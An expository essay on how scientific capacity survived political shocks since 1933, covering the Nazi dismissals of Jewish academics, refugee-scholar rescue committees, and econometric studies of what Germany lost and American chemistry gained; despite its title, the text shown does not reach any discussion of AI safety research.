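# How scientific capacity has survived political shocks, 1933 to 2026, and what this means for AI safety research

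## What is scientific capacity, and how can politics remove it?

Scientific capacity is what a field needs to produce research: trained people, the teams they work in, data and instruments, money, legal standing, and ties to outside partners. It takes decades to build, but governments have removed large parts of it within months. Since 1933 they have dismissed scientists for their ancestry or opinions, driven a university out of its country, cut research budgets, taken public data offline, and withdrawn from shared research programmes. Soviet science lost the state that funded it when the Soviet Union collapsed.

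A political shock is a government act or collapse that removes part of scientific capacity for reasons other than scientific merit. Closing a laboratory because its work is weak is not a political shock. A hedge is any measure, taken before or after the shock, that limits the loss. Fellowships for exiled scholars, emergency grants and backup copies of datasets are hedges, though they protect different things.

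### The six parts of capacity

Statisticians usually measure a country's research by its spending and headcount. Wagner and Whetsell (2023), in *Developing an Index of National Research Capacity*, added the conditions under which scientists work. They ran a factor analysis, which finds measures that rise and fall together, on fourteen indicators for 172 countries from 2013 to 2021. The indicators fell into two groups. One covers quantities such as research spending, authors, institutions and papers with foreign co-authors, and the other covers the political setting, including the rule of law, political stability and academic freedom. Countries that scored higher on either group also tended to have more heavily cited papers, though this correlation cannot show that academic freedom causes good science. Because the two groups are statistically distinct, a country can have strong laboratories,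 and so a lot to lose, but weak protections around them.

Studying shocks requires a finer breakdown of scientific capacity than a country-level index, which doesn't show what happens inside a laboratory. The obvious part is people, both students and professors. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, reviewed research on earlier crises and found that when senior scientists leave, doctoral students lose the mentors who would have trained them, which carries the loss into the next generation.

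Teams are a separate part of scientific capacity because colleagues collectively hold know-how that nobody has fully written down, usually called tacit knowledge. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned its builders or taken on someone from the team. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge he mapped, four involved a person moving for a long period. One British group made what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. The builders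 often did not know which details mattered. For example, one laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which physicists at the time thought insignificant. The study covers one small device in one period, and Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent it unaided. Still, it suggests that publications are a poor replacement for the group that wrote them, and that scattering a team over ten host universities loses some of its shared know-how even if every member finds a job.

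Money can replace some data and instruments much more easily than others. Ganguli and Waldinger found that 22 of Ukraine's top 100 universities had suffered damage after the Russian invasion of 2022, but the number of papers from those universities fell no faster that year than the number from undamaged ones. Papers appear with long delays, so some of the harm may not have shown yet. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) summarises a study of laboratory fires, floods and explosions, in which scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less for a long time afterwards. Losing a dataset that nobody can collect again, such as last year's temperatures, presumably does similar harm.

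Money should be the easiest part to restore, since one funder's money buys the same things as another's, but researchers may leave science before new funding arrives. Ganguli and Waldinger point to researchers who left after the Soviet collapse because of low salaries and a lack of materials, and they warn that layoffs often lead people to change occupation permanently.

Legal standing covers the permissions research depends on, such as a scientist's right to hold a post, a university's right to award degrees, a visa, or membership of a funding programme. Losing it can stop research even when everything else is intact. Legal limits can also block ways of protecting scientific capacity. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine barred men between 18 and 60 from leaving the country, so most of its male scientists could not take up fellowships abroad.

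The sixth part is ties to outside partners through co-authorship, conferences, shared facilities and foreign journals. Bozeman and Mangematin (2004), in *Editor's Introduction*, say that scientists depend on social networks as much as they depend on electron microscopes and supercomputers.

### Which shock removes which part

Each kind of shock removes one or two parts directly. Others tend to go later, and the delay matters for anyone planning a hedge.

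| Kind of shock | Example | Parts it removes at once | Parts that tend to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Nazi Germany, from 1933 | People, legal standing | Teams, outside ties |
| Expulsion of a university | Central European University, Budapest | Legal standing | People, teams |
| State collapse | The Soviet Union, 1991 | Money, legal standing | People, teams, instruments |
| Budget cuts | US federal research grants, 2025 | Money | People, teams |
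| Data removal | US federal climate and health data, 2025 | Data | The staff who maintain the data |
| Exclusion from a programme | Switzerland and the EU's Horizon Europe, 2021 | Outside ties, money | People |
| Severed ties | Western institutions and Russia, 2022 | Outside ties | Shared data and instruments |

Nearly every row of the table involves people. When a government restores a budget after three years, the funding returns at once, but by then some of the scientists have retrained or emigrated, and their teams are gone too.

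### The hedges, and what each can save

A rescue scheme pays for threatened or dismissed scholars to work at a host institution, usually abroad and for one to three years. With an invitation, a foreign government or university offers posts to particular scientists it wants, whether or not they are in danger. Moving a whole programme or university keeps the team together, and if Collins is right about tacit knowledge, this should preserve more scientific capacity than moving the same people one at a time.

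Other hedges leave the scientists where they are. In-place grants use foreign or private money to pay them to keep working in their own country. Substitute funders, such as regional governments, universities and donors, take over when a national government stops paying. Guaranteed replacement money is a promise to pay researchers what a shared programme would have paid them, typically made by a government that risks losing access to that programme. Copies of data are kept on servers that the government holding the originals does not control.

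Whether any of these hedges has worked depends on whether it was meant to preserve a scientist's career, a field's worldwide output or one country's capacity. A hedge can save the first two while the country loses its capacity entirely. If a physicist flees and thrives abroad, her career and her contribution to physics continue, but her old post is still unfilled. A career can also survive without much research in it, as when an exiled chemist finds a teaching post with no laboratory.

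Ganguli and Waldinger discuss this tension in the case of Ukraine. They note that fellowships abroad protect scientists' livelihoods and bring researchers to the host countries. But few scientists returned home after earlier wars, and emigrants tend to draw former colleagues after them, so they want grants and remote fellowships for people who stay. This objection to fellowships abroad is weaker where a government has already dismissed its scientists. When foreign universities hired dismissed German professors in 1933, German science had already lost them, but hiring a Ukrainian whose department is still open may well take something from Ukrainian science. Grants for scientists who stay can preserve a country's capacity when the state is merely poor, but they do little for a scientist whom the state has banned from working.

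### When a hedge is worth its cost

A hedge uses up money and time that could have gone into research, so it has to earn them back. A simple test is that a hedge pays when

p × L × r > c

where p is the chance of the shock, L the share of capacity the shock would remove, r the share of that loss the hedge would save, and c the cost of the hedge as a share of capacity. Take some invented numbers: a 20% chance of a shock (p = 0.2) that would remove half of a field's capacity (L = 0.5), and a hedge that would save 30% of the loss (r = 0.3). The product is 0.03, so the hedge is worth buying if it costs less than 3% of capacity.

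The chance of a shock, p, is usually the number people know least about, so it helps to work out how high it must be for the hedge to be worthwhile. The hedge is worthwhile when p is greater than c / (L × r). If it uses 1% of capacity, and L and r keep the same invented values, that means any chance above about 6.7%. Two people who put the risk at 10% and 40% can then agree to adopt the hedge without agreeing on the risk.

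The value of r depends on whose loss we count. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rescue scheme saves 30% of the lost output for the field worldwide but only 5% for the home country. With the same p and L, the scheme is worth 3% of capacity to the field and 0.5% to the country. If it costs 1%, a foreign foundation that cares about the field should fund it, but a home government that cares only about its own universities should spend the money on something else.

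The hedge's value also depends on timing. Once the shock has come, p is 1, and the same hedge is worth up to 15% of capacity. That makes waiting attractive, and it can be reasonable for emergency grants. It is a mistake for copies of data, because r drops to almost nothing once someone has deleted the only copy.

The formula is crude in two ways. Its terms must all cover the same period, or a two-year loss counts the same as a fifty-year one. It also uses averages, but a field that has lost its last experienced team may be unable to restart, so its funders could reasonably pay more than the break-even price.

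### How researchers estimate the effect of a shock

Filling in L and r requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the shock or without the hedge. Nobody can observe that, so economists construct a stand-in from a comparison group. The common method is difference-in-differences, which Sutton, Francetic and colleagues (2026), in *Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies*, set out in its simplest form with two groups and two periods:

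effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

In an invented example, departments that lost staff go from 100 papers a year to 70, while departments that lost nobody go from 100 to 90. The estimated effect is a loss of 20 papers a year, because the other 10 would have been lost anyway. This holds only under the parallel trends assumption, that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the shock. Sutton and colleagues caution that this assumption gets harder to defend the longer the follow-up, which is a problem here because we often want to know what remains after thirty years. The method also assumes that the shock does not affect the comparison group. In science it often does, because a department that kept all its staff may still have lost co-authors elsewhere, which makes the estimate too small.

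Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, applied the method to chemists who fled to the United States. They compared 60 US Patent Office classes of invention in which a German Jewish émigré held a patent with 106 in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the rest. The Joint Data Center's summary of the study, *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, adds that the yearly estimates are close to zero before 1933, which is consistent with parallel trends, and highest in the 1950s and early 1960s. The estimate shrinks noticeably when Moser and colleagues allow each class its own earlier trend.

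Even with a comparison group, the émigrés may be getting credit for growth they did not cause, because they may have worked in fields that were about to flourish in America regardless. Researchers can address this with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the outcome only by affecting who was exposed. Moser and colleagues used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, which the chemists had entered before anyone could guess which fields would flourish in America after the Nazis took power. Using only the part of the émigrés' presence that these earlier fields predict, they estimate an increase of 71%. They conclude that the 31% was too low, possibly because anti-Semitism kept the newcomers out of the most promising fields. The direction of the effect looks secure, but its size is much less certain, because the 71% estimate assumes that the dismissed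 chemists affected American invention only by coming to America. If those who settled in Britain also stimulated American inventors, through their publications for example, the method would attribute that effect to the chemists who came to America.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) studied both the Nazi dismissals and the wartime bombing of universities. Its results are in standard deviations, which let researchers compare fields that publish at different rates. One standard deviation is roughly how far a typical department is from the average. Losing 10% of scientists lowered output by a lasting 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of physical capital lowered it by 0.05, and that reduction faded. If output followed a bell curve, the first drop would take a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and the second to the 48th. These figures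 are not percentages of output, so they cannot be used directly as L in the break-even test.

Even simple counts can differ. Ganguli and Waldinger report four estimates of the share of Ukrainian researchers who had emigrated: 0.2% in an online register of researchers in October 2022, 5.4% of 535 leading scientists based on the affiliations on their papers, about 10% according to the Ukrainian ministry, and 18.9% in a survey from early 2023. The estimates cover different dates and populations, and each misses some people. The one based on affiliations, for example, doesn't count a scientist who moves to Munich but keeps publishing under a Kharkiv address.

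People also remember the famous successes and forget the failures, which distorts the picture further. Accounts of the 1930s emigration focus on Leo Szilard, Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and the other refugee physicists who worked on the American atomic bomb. Much of their work was classified and rarely patented, so it is among the hardest to measure. The less famous chemists are easier to count. Moser and colleagues started with all 93 chemists whom German and Austrian universities dismissed between 1933 and 1941. Twenty-six later worked in the United States, 26 in Britain and a little over thirty elsewhere, from Turkey to Latin America. Fewer than ten have no listed post abroad. Half of the 26 in the United States never appear on an American patent. Judging a rescue scheme requires a similarly complete list, including the applicants it turned away and the scholars who never applied.

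## Who got out of Nazi Germany, and who chose them?

*Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) compiles a nearly complete list of the Jewish academics whom Nazi Germany dismissed. It draws on 76 studies of single universities or subjects, a register of displaced scholars first published in 1936, and records such as shipping lists and obituaries. The list contains 1,370 people, and the paper establishes where 1,327 of them were on the eve of the war and near its end. Among these academics, 74% had emigrated by January 1939 and 81% by January 1945, compared with 31% and 51% of German Jews as a whole.

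### The law of 7 April 1933

German universities belonged to the civil service, so the new government could dismiss their staff by statute. The Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service retired all civil servants "not of Aryan descent", and an implementing decree extended this to anyone with a single Jewish parent or grandparent, including baptised Christians. The government also used the law against political opponents. Dismissed civil servants with less than ten years' service got no pension, according to the translation in German History in Documents and Images, *Law for the Reestablishment of the Professional Civil Service*.

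The law exempted three groups of Jewish civil servants: those in service since 1 August 1914, those who had fought at the front in the First World War, and those who had lost a father or son in it. Officials read these exemptions narrowly. An army doctor who had worked in a field hospital did not count as having fought. Some exempt scholars left anyway, including the Nobel laureate physicist James Franck, who resigned in protest. About 77% of the academics Becker and colleagues traced lost their posts in 1933 or 1934. The Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 ended the exemptions, and most of the others lost their posts soon afterwards. By 1939 about 20% of all German academics, Jewish or not, had lost their posts.

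The Nazi government dismissed scholars but did not expel them. Until October 1941 it let Jews emigrate, though it used a "flight tax" to confiscate the assets of those who did. But most dismissed scholars lacked a job abroad, and often the visa that depended on one.

### Who paid, and who chose

In Britain, William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, set up the Academic Assistance Council in May 1933. Leo Szilard had urged him to create a university in exile. *Nazi persecution* (Kohn, 2009), a lecture to the council's modern successor, reports that Beveridge thought this impractical and preferred to place the exiles in existing universities. His plan was quicker, but it scattered teams.

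By August 1933 the council had raised £10,000, mostly from British academics and a Jewish charity. LSE staff gave between 1% and 3% of their salaries. A married scholar received £250 a year and an unmarried one £180, so £10,000 would have supported 40 married scholars for a year. Some of the money went to people who could not leave Germany, an early example of in-place grants.

The council worked mainly as a clearing house. It recommended scholars but could not make universities take them. Applicants filled in a questionnaire about their field, age, religion, languages, former income and preferred country, as Cox describes in a history of the council, and the council passed their details to universities. Its president, the physicist Ernest Rutherford, wrote to every British vice-chancellor asking for openings. Most were willing to offer facilities but were less certain about money.

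The Academic Assistance Council was also careful about appearances. It avoided criticising the German government, because a ban would have made it illegal for Germans to write to it. The Royal Society, which lent it two attic rooms, wanted no Jews on the Council's executive committee. This caution did not overcome professional self-interest. Nearly a third of the roughly 1,200 academics dismissed in the first wave had worked in medicine, but until the war British doctors successfully opposed letting refugee doctors practise.

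In 1936 the council became the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning, and by the outbreak of war it had helped at least 900 scholars. Becker and colleagues found that only 246 of the dismissed academics in their data were in Britain in 1945. The difference is unsurprising because the society also helped non-Jewish scholars and found people work in the United States, South America and Turkey.

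The main American body was the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars, which Stephen Duggan, director of the Institute of International Education, ran from New York. Its founders expected resentment from unemployed American academics, so they offered universities "honorary chairs" that outside donors would fully fund for two or three years (Malherek, 2019, *Walter Kotschnig and the German Refugee Scholar Crisis*). Foundations supplied most of the money. The committee's executive chose among the applicants using colleagues' recommendations, interview reports and American officials' assessments of each scholar's teaching and personality.

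Sources disagree about how many people the Emergency Committee helped. Malherek gives 288 and cites a 1948 history that Duggan co-wrote. The New York Public Library's online guide, *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars records*, cites the same book but gives 335, out of some 6,000 scholars and other professionals who appealed for help. The better total is 335, because the library holds the committee's case files and sorts them by whether the committee granted aid. Malherek's 288 may cover only grants for university placements and not the committee's fellowships, but neither source explains the difference. By the library's figures, about one applicant in eighteen received a grant.

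Dismissed scholars also organised themselves, founding the Notgemeinschaft deutscher Wissenschaftler im Ausland (roughly, the emergency association of German scholars abroad) in Zurich in 1933. Kohn credits it with placing around 50 academics at the new University of Istanbul. Becker and colleagues count 51 Jewish academics who worked there at some point between 1934 and 1945, more than at any other foreign university except Cambridge, which had 57. Their count leaves out non-Jewish exiles and does not record who arranged each post, so it supports Kohn's figure but does not confirm it. Only 36 of the academics on their list were in Turkey in 1945, which suggests that many had left.

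The New School for Social Research in New York both rescued scholars and employed them, so its president, Alvin Johnson, did not have to persuade another university to take anyone. In October 1933 he opened a graduate faculty with fourteen refugee scholars, mostly social scientists, and by 1940 the school had about fifty.

These organisations exchanged lists and shared donors, so adding up their totals would count some people twice. Walter Kotschnig, an Austrian political scientist, coordinated much of the work for the League of Nations' refugee commission. He thought only about half of the roughly 1,200 dismissed scholars were worth placing, and Malherek writes that officers of the other committees generally agreed. In 1939 Kotschnig wrote of his own part, "I do not know whether I have placed a single one."

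At first, few displaced scholars found permanent work. The news agency JTA published figures from the commission that put the number displaced at 1,200 to 1,300. About 600 had emigrated and more than 400 of those had work, but only about 180 had permanent jobs. The British and American committees had both expected the crisis to be temporary. In 1934 the physiologist A. V. Hill, a leader of the British council, worried that the exiles would have to take up other work and be lost to scholarship, but he did not yet fear for their lives.

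### Saving intellect or saving lives

The Rockefeller Foundation began helping dismissed scholars in 1933. It usually paid half a scholar's salary, and the host institution or another donor had to pay the rest. In June 1940, as France was falling, the foundation's director for the social sciences, Joseph Willits, proposed bringing the best scholars in the overrun countries to the United States. He wanted the foundation to "shop for the best" cold-bloodedly, because this would also improve American universities.

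The foundation's vice-president, Thomas Appleget, objected. He foresaw confusion between "the hardboiled desire to save intellect and the humanitarian desire to save lives", and proposed giving $100,000 to Duggan's institute instead. Two days later he changed his mind. He now argued that the foundation was best equipped to choose the scholars, so handing over the decision would only disguise its responsibility for the choice.

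According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation required a scholar to be outstanding, in their productive years, out of a job and generally in some danger, likely to improve American scholarship, and sure of a teaching post for at least two years. Danger alone did not qualify a scholar. The foundation set aside money for a hundred people and made 89 awards. Fifty-two of those scholars reached America and took up teaching posts. Six accepted and spent part of their travel money but never got out of Europe. The foundation cancelled the other 31 grants because the scholars could not leave or declined.

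The foundation is usually said to have aided 303 scholars between 1933 and 1945. That total includes the 37 whose emergency awards did not bring them to America, so it is a count of awards rather than rescues. Only 58% of the emergency awards brought scholars to America as intended, even though the foundation had selected people whom American universities wanted.

By the summer of 1940, escape had become difficult even for Otto Meyerhof, a Nobel laureate in medicine. He had a post at the University of Pennsylvania and American visas, but the armistice between France and Germany barred German citizens from leaving France. The foundation, the university and the State Department all failed to get him exit papers. The Unitarian Service Committee eventually smuggled him and his wife out, and they crossed the Pyrenees on foot. In Lisbon, the foundation's officer reported 20,000 people waiting for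 passage to America, many of them ready to pay far more than the fare. Waiting until the danger was certain (p = 1 in the break-even test) had made rescue much less likely to work (a lower r).

In May 1942 Willits wanted to close the programme because it was turning into relief work. By then the German government had banned Jewish emigration and begun systematically deporting Jews to death camps.

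### Colleagues who left first

Besides committees, personal contacts helped some academics get out. The mathematician Richard Courant left Göttingen in 1933 and settled at New York University. Becker and colleagues found documents showing that he helped eight other mathematicians find posts. To test whether such ties mattered in general, they counted how many Jewish colleagues each academic had in the same subject and city between 1929 and 1933 who had left Germany by January 1935. The average academic had about eleven such colleagues.

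A scholar in high demand might have worked in several departments, and so have more of these ties, but would have found a job abroad anyway. Because this would make a simple comparison misleading, Becker and colleagues controlled for where each person had worked, in which subject and for how long, so that the remaining differences came from staff turnover. For example, Stefan Cohn-Vossen moved from Göttingen to Cologne in 1930 and was later an early emigrant. Mathematicians who had overlapped with him at Göttingen had one more useful tie than those who arrived after he left.

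They then used an instrumental variable, the number of a scholar's colleagues whom the government dismissed in 1933 or 1934. The timing of a colleague's dismissal depended largely on the exemptions. Whether a colleague had fought at the front in 1916 should affect a scholar's own prospects in 1938 only through the help that colleague could give from abroad.

Ten more ties to early leavers raised the chance of emigrating by 1939 by 5 percentage points, and the effect was the same by 1945. As a check, Becker and colleagues reassigned the academics' subjects at random 1,000 times, and none of the fake networks produced an effect as large. Five points is modest given that 74% left. It is similar to the effect of having worked abroad before 1933, and less than half the 11.5-point advantage of scholars in the top tenth for reputation over those in the bottom half. But among those still in Germany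 in January 1935, fewer than half of whom got out by 1939, ten more ties added almost 14 points. This estimate is less secure because leaving early was itself a choice.

Ties weakened quickly after colleagues parted. Ten more ties to people who were still colleagues in 1933 added 9.7 points, against 5.0 for people whose paths had separated a year or more earlier, though the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ties also mattered more in the humanities and social sciences (14.8 points) than in the natural sciences and medicine (3.5 points). Foreign universities already read German scientific journals, so they could judge a chemist from her papers, but they needed personal recommendations more when judging a historian.

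Early leavers also drew others to their own destination. Academics with ten more ties to colleagues in the United States or Britain were 43 percentage points more likely to go to one of those countries and 30 points less likely to go elsewhere. These figures are correlations, because the date of a dismissal does not predict where someone went. Ten ties is also a large difference, since the average academic had fewer than six such ties. Two academics who had been colleagues in Germany had a 5% chance of working in the same foreign city and subject at some point between 1934 and 1945, compared with 0.3% for two who had not. Old ties therefore helped bring people back together, but most pairs of colleagues never worked together again.

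### Could American universities have saved more?

Laurel Leff, a journalism professor at Northeastern University, argues in her book *Well Worth Saving* that American universities turned away many scholars they could have saved. Her case rests on the 1924 immigration law, which set a yearly quota of immigrants for each country. Professors who planned to go on teaching in the United States could apply for non-quota visas, and the government could issue any number of these. It issued only 944 to professors between 1933 and 1941, Leff told Inside Higher Ed. Other professors came on ordinary quota visas and are missing from that count because nobody recorded their professions.

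The State Department made non-quota visas hard to get. An applicant needed an appointment of one year, or sometimes two, at an American university. Officials also required continuous teaching during the two years before immigration, which ruled out most people who had lost their posts in 1933 and applied later. They rejected researchers and librarians for not being classroom teachers.

A job offer could therefore decide whether a scholar escaped. Leff found that universities preferred mid-career scholars who were neither communist nor fascist. Many universities did not want Jews. Hamilton College would consider only "Aryans", and Dartmouth would consider a refugee who was not "too Jewish". When Kotschnig toured American campuses in 1936, someone asked him for scholars who were "only remotely Jewish".

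Leff also found that universities disfavoured women. This is harder to reconcile with the data from Germany, where women were about 10 percentage points more likely to have emigrated by 1945 than men of the same academic rank and age. But women made up only 4% of the list, and many of them had gone to countries other than the United States. Comparing academics of the same rank also leaves out the discrimination that had already kept women in junior posts. *WWII's Refugee Academics and the Myth of a Welcoming American Academy*, The Nation's review of Leff's book, describes two women whose junior rank counted against them when they applied to American universities.

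Leff's figures weaken the argument by the foundation's defenders that immigration quotas prevented it from bringing more people. The quotas were mostly or wholly full only in 1938 and 1939. Over the whole Nazi period, the United States admitted about 200,000 refugees from Nazi Europe, while the quotas allowed about 550,000. The discretion of consular officials restricted immigration more than the quotas did. A foundation could not overrule these officials, but more job offers would have given more scholars a claim to a visa.

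The Depression is a better excuse, though only a partial one. Universities had little money, and many American academics were out of work. But where outside donors covered the whole salary, as the Emergency Committee's did, a university could hire a scholar for two years at almost no cost, and faced the main expense only if it kept the scholar on. Lack of money may explain why permanent posts were scarce, but it does not explain a preference for "Aryans".

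According to the review, in 1940 Dartmouth's president wanted an economic historian who was not "obviously Jewish", which ruled out the French historian Marc Bloch. But in October 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation invited Bloch into its emergency programme, and by April 1941 he had American visas for himself, his wife and four of their six children. A French law of that year then barred men aged 18 to 40 from leaving, which trapped his eldest sons, and he would not go without them. He joined the Resistance, and the Gestapo shot him in 1944. Bloch therefore had a way to America despite Dartmouth's prejudice. An earlier job offer might have got the whole family out before the French law, though nobody can know.

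Leff says that thousands more professors could have come to American universities on non-quota visas. Becker and colleagues' list sets a much lower limit on how many lives were at stake among scholars who had held posts in Germany itself. They report that 94% of those listed escaped the Holocaust. The other 6%, about 80 people, includes suicides under persecution and fifteen people who survived the camps. The 94% includes people who died in Germany of other causes, sometimes perhaps hastened by persecution, so it is not a count of successful escapes.

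The thousands Leff describes must therefore have come largely from elsewhere in Europe or found refuge in another country. From 1938 the Emergency Committee accepted applications from every country that Germany overran, and its 6,000 applicants included professionals who had never held a university post. No complete list of these people exists, so nobody can say how many of those the committee turned away survived.

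## What did Germany lose and the receiving countries gain?

A headcount understates what German science lost in the dismissals. In a 2012 draft of his study of dismissals and bombing, Waldinger listed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at the 35 universities that existed in 1926 and were still in Germany or Austria after the war. The Nazi government dismissed fewer than a fifth of them, but in physics and mathematics, the dismissed scientists' papers had received most of the citations.

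| Subject | Share of scientists dismissed, 1933–40 | Their share of papers in leading journals, 1928–32 | Their share of citations to those papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64.0% |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

The losses varied widely, even within one university. Heidelberg lost three of its five mathematicians and two of its 19 chemists, but none of its physicists. This variation let Waldinger compare departments that lost many members with departments in the same country that lost none. He followed 105 departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, and measured each department's output by counting the papers its members published in leading journals around each date.

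Allied bombing gave him a second comparison, because luck largely determined which laboratories burned. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination, and no bombing directive ever listed a university as a target.

### People and buildings

Waldinger found that losing a tenth of its scientists lowered a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations, an effect that still persisted in 1980. Losing a tenth of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect had disappeared by 1961.

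Scaling up the estimates for a 10% loss, a department that lost a quarter of its scientists would see its output fall by 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 standard deviations. Losing a quarter of its buildings would lower output by 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 standard deviations. If output follows a bell curve, a median department would drop to about the 31st percentile after losing the scientists, or the 45th after losing the buildings.

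This scaling assumes that every departure does the same harm, as does Waldinger's model, which estimates a single effect per scientist lost. The average department had about ten scientists, so 10% means one person. A department might cope with one departure by sharing out the teaching, then collapse when it loses the last person who can supervise a thesis in algebra. Or the first departure might do most of the damage, if that person was the reason the others had come. Losses can also compound. In 1950, departments that had lost both a scientist and a tenth of their buildings were 0.03 standard deviations worse off than the two separate effects would predict.

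Who leaves also matters a great deal. Dismissing one scientist in the top 5% for citations lowered a department's long-run output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, more than the straight-line estimate for losing a quarter of an average department.

According to the draft, departments with dismissals published about 9,600 fewer papers in leading journals between 1933 and 1980 than they otherwise would have. This is a reduction of 33.5%, so L in the break-even test was about a third for these departments over nearly fifty years. The draft's figures for individual departments imply that they had lost about a fifth of their scientists. Bombing reduced the number of papers from the departments it hit by 5.7% between 1944 and 1980.

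Germany as a whole may have lost a smaller share, because some departments had no dismissals and may have benefited from their rivals' troubles. If a gifted young physicist took a post in Heidelberg because Göttingen had declined, the comparison counts a loss for Göttingen although Germany still had the physicist. The comparison can also understate Germany's loss, because it leaves out anything that harmed all German departments equally, such as isolation from foreign colleagues.

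The dismissals also do not fully explain why the United States overtook Germany. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), an early draft on a related question, cites a 2008 study by Weinberg for the view that the dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift in scientific leadership. This is compatible with a loss of a third in the affected departments, since American science might have pulled ahead even if Germany had kept everyone.

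The gap between the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings is also smaller than the headline figures suggest. University archives often described bomb damage only roughly, and such errors make an effect look smaller than it was. After correcting for them with a second set of records, Waldinger estimated that losing 10% of buildings lowered output by 0.13 standard deviations in 1950 and by 0.11 in 1961. On these figures, the effect of the bombing lasted until about 1970 and was initially more than half as large as the effect of the dismissals.

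Post-war governments and universities also focused on rebuilding the bombed departments. Bonn, Karlsruhe and Hannover made students work up to 1,000 hours each on reconstruction. The bombing estimate therefore shows how a department recovers when someone replaces what it lost, not that buildings matter little. Waldinger is cautious about applying the result today because science now relies much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators.

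### Why the loss lasted

Unfilled posts do not fully explain why the departments published less. The departments stayed smaller than they would otherwise have been until 1970, but by 1980 they had recovered their size and their output was still lower.

The more important reason is that the departments hired weaker scientists. Waldinger measured the quality of new hires by the citations they received over their careers. Each dismissal lowered the average quality of a department's later hires by 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations, and this effect was also still visible in 1980. The fall was steeper where the department had lost a star, because good scientists attract others. At Göttingen, the mathematician David Hilbert helped attract the theoretical physicist Max Born, who then used his influence to hire James Franck. Göttingen lost both Born and Franck in 1933, along with any scientists they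 would have helped recruit later.

The damaged departments had a chance to catch up after the war. Germany had lost Breslau and Königsberg, and most scientists from the three universities there moved to universities farther west. Departments with gaps could have hired the best of them, but the damage persisted.

New hires were weaker partly because their training was weaker. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed all 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He rated each department by how often other researchers cited the work its professors had done before the dismissals. He then compared how students' careers changed in departments where that rating fell and in those where it did not.

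Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians in 1933 and 1934, and Berlin lost 5 of 13. When the Nazi education minister asked Hilbert at a banquet in 1934 how mathematics was doing in Göttingen now that it was free of Jewish influence, Hilbert replied, "There is really none any more." Replacing the lost mathematicians usually took years, partly because the German states did not want to pay a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary at the same time.

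The effect on students was large. A fall of one standard deviation in the quality of professors reduced a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%. It also reduced the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points, from an average of 19%, and lifetime citations by about six, from an average of eleven.

The estimated harm to students reflects the loss of good teachers, not just the upheaval of the dismissals. This is because the estimate also draws on departments, including Bonn and Kiel, where average quality rose because the dismissed professors were less cited than the ones who stayed. It probably understates the harm, because the data cover only students who finished a doctorate.

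Universities later hired from among these students, often choosing their own. Among mathematicians who earned doctorates between 1912 and 1940 and later got a post at a German university, almost 20% got it at the university that had trained them. A department that trained its students badly in 1935 could therefore still have been employing them in 1965.

Established professors suffered much less. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012), the published version of the 2009 draft, studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. If working near good colleagues makes scientists more productive, those whose departments lost many people should have published less afterwards. Waldinger found no sign of this, even where the colleagues who left had been outstanding.

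But according to the 2009 draft, physicists who lost a co-author of average quality published about 13% less, and chemists 16.5% less. The drop appeared only if the two had written together in the previous four years, and many of these co-authors worked at other universities. This result deserves less weight than the finding on local colleagues, because only that finding appears in the published abstract.

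In another abstract for the same research, Waldinger explains the difference between students and professors. Young researchers depend on their own department because they do not yet have a professional network outside it, while professors depend on their co-authors, wherever those are. The case for keeping teams together therefore applies to people who actually work together, and sharing a department does not by itself mean that they do.

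A purge can therefore look less harmful than it is. In 1938, the publications of the remaining professors would have shown little sign of damage from the dismissals. Most of the later harm was to students who had barely begun their careers and to appointments not yet made.

### What American chemistry gained

The best measure of what a receiving country gained comes from Moser and colleagues, who found that American patenting rose 31% in the émigré chemists' fields. Germany had led the world in chemistry, so any field in which German professors patented might have been promising. Moser and colleagues therefore compared the émigrés' fields with those of other German chemists, which might have been promising for the same reason.

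The averages show how the comparison works. Before the dismissals, American inventors took out 149 patents a year in each of the émigrés' fields and 218 in each of the others. Afterwards they took out 287 and 249. The difference-in-differences calculation is therefore

(287 − 149) − (249 − 218) = 107 extra patents per field per year

Moser and colleagues then allowed for other factors that affect patenting, including the age of each field, foreign patenting in it, and agreements between companies to pool patents. This reduced the figure to about 75, or 31% of the average in the comparison fields. They left out the émigrés' own patents, so the increase comes entirely from other people's work.

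Patenting also grew more in fields where the émigrés held more patents. The increase was about 17 patents a year where they held one, which is too small to distinguish from chance. It was 95 where they held two and 130 where they held three or more.

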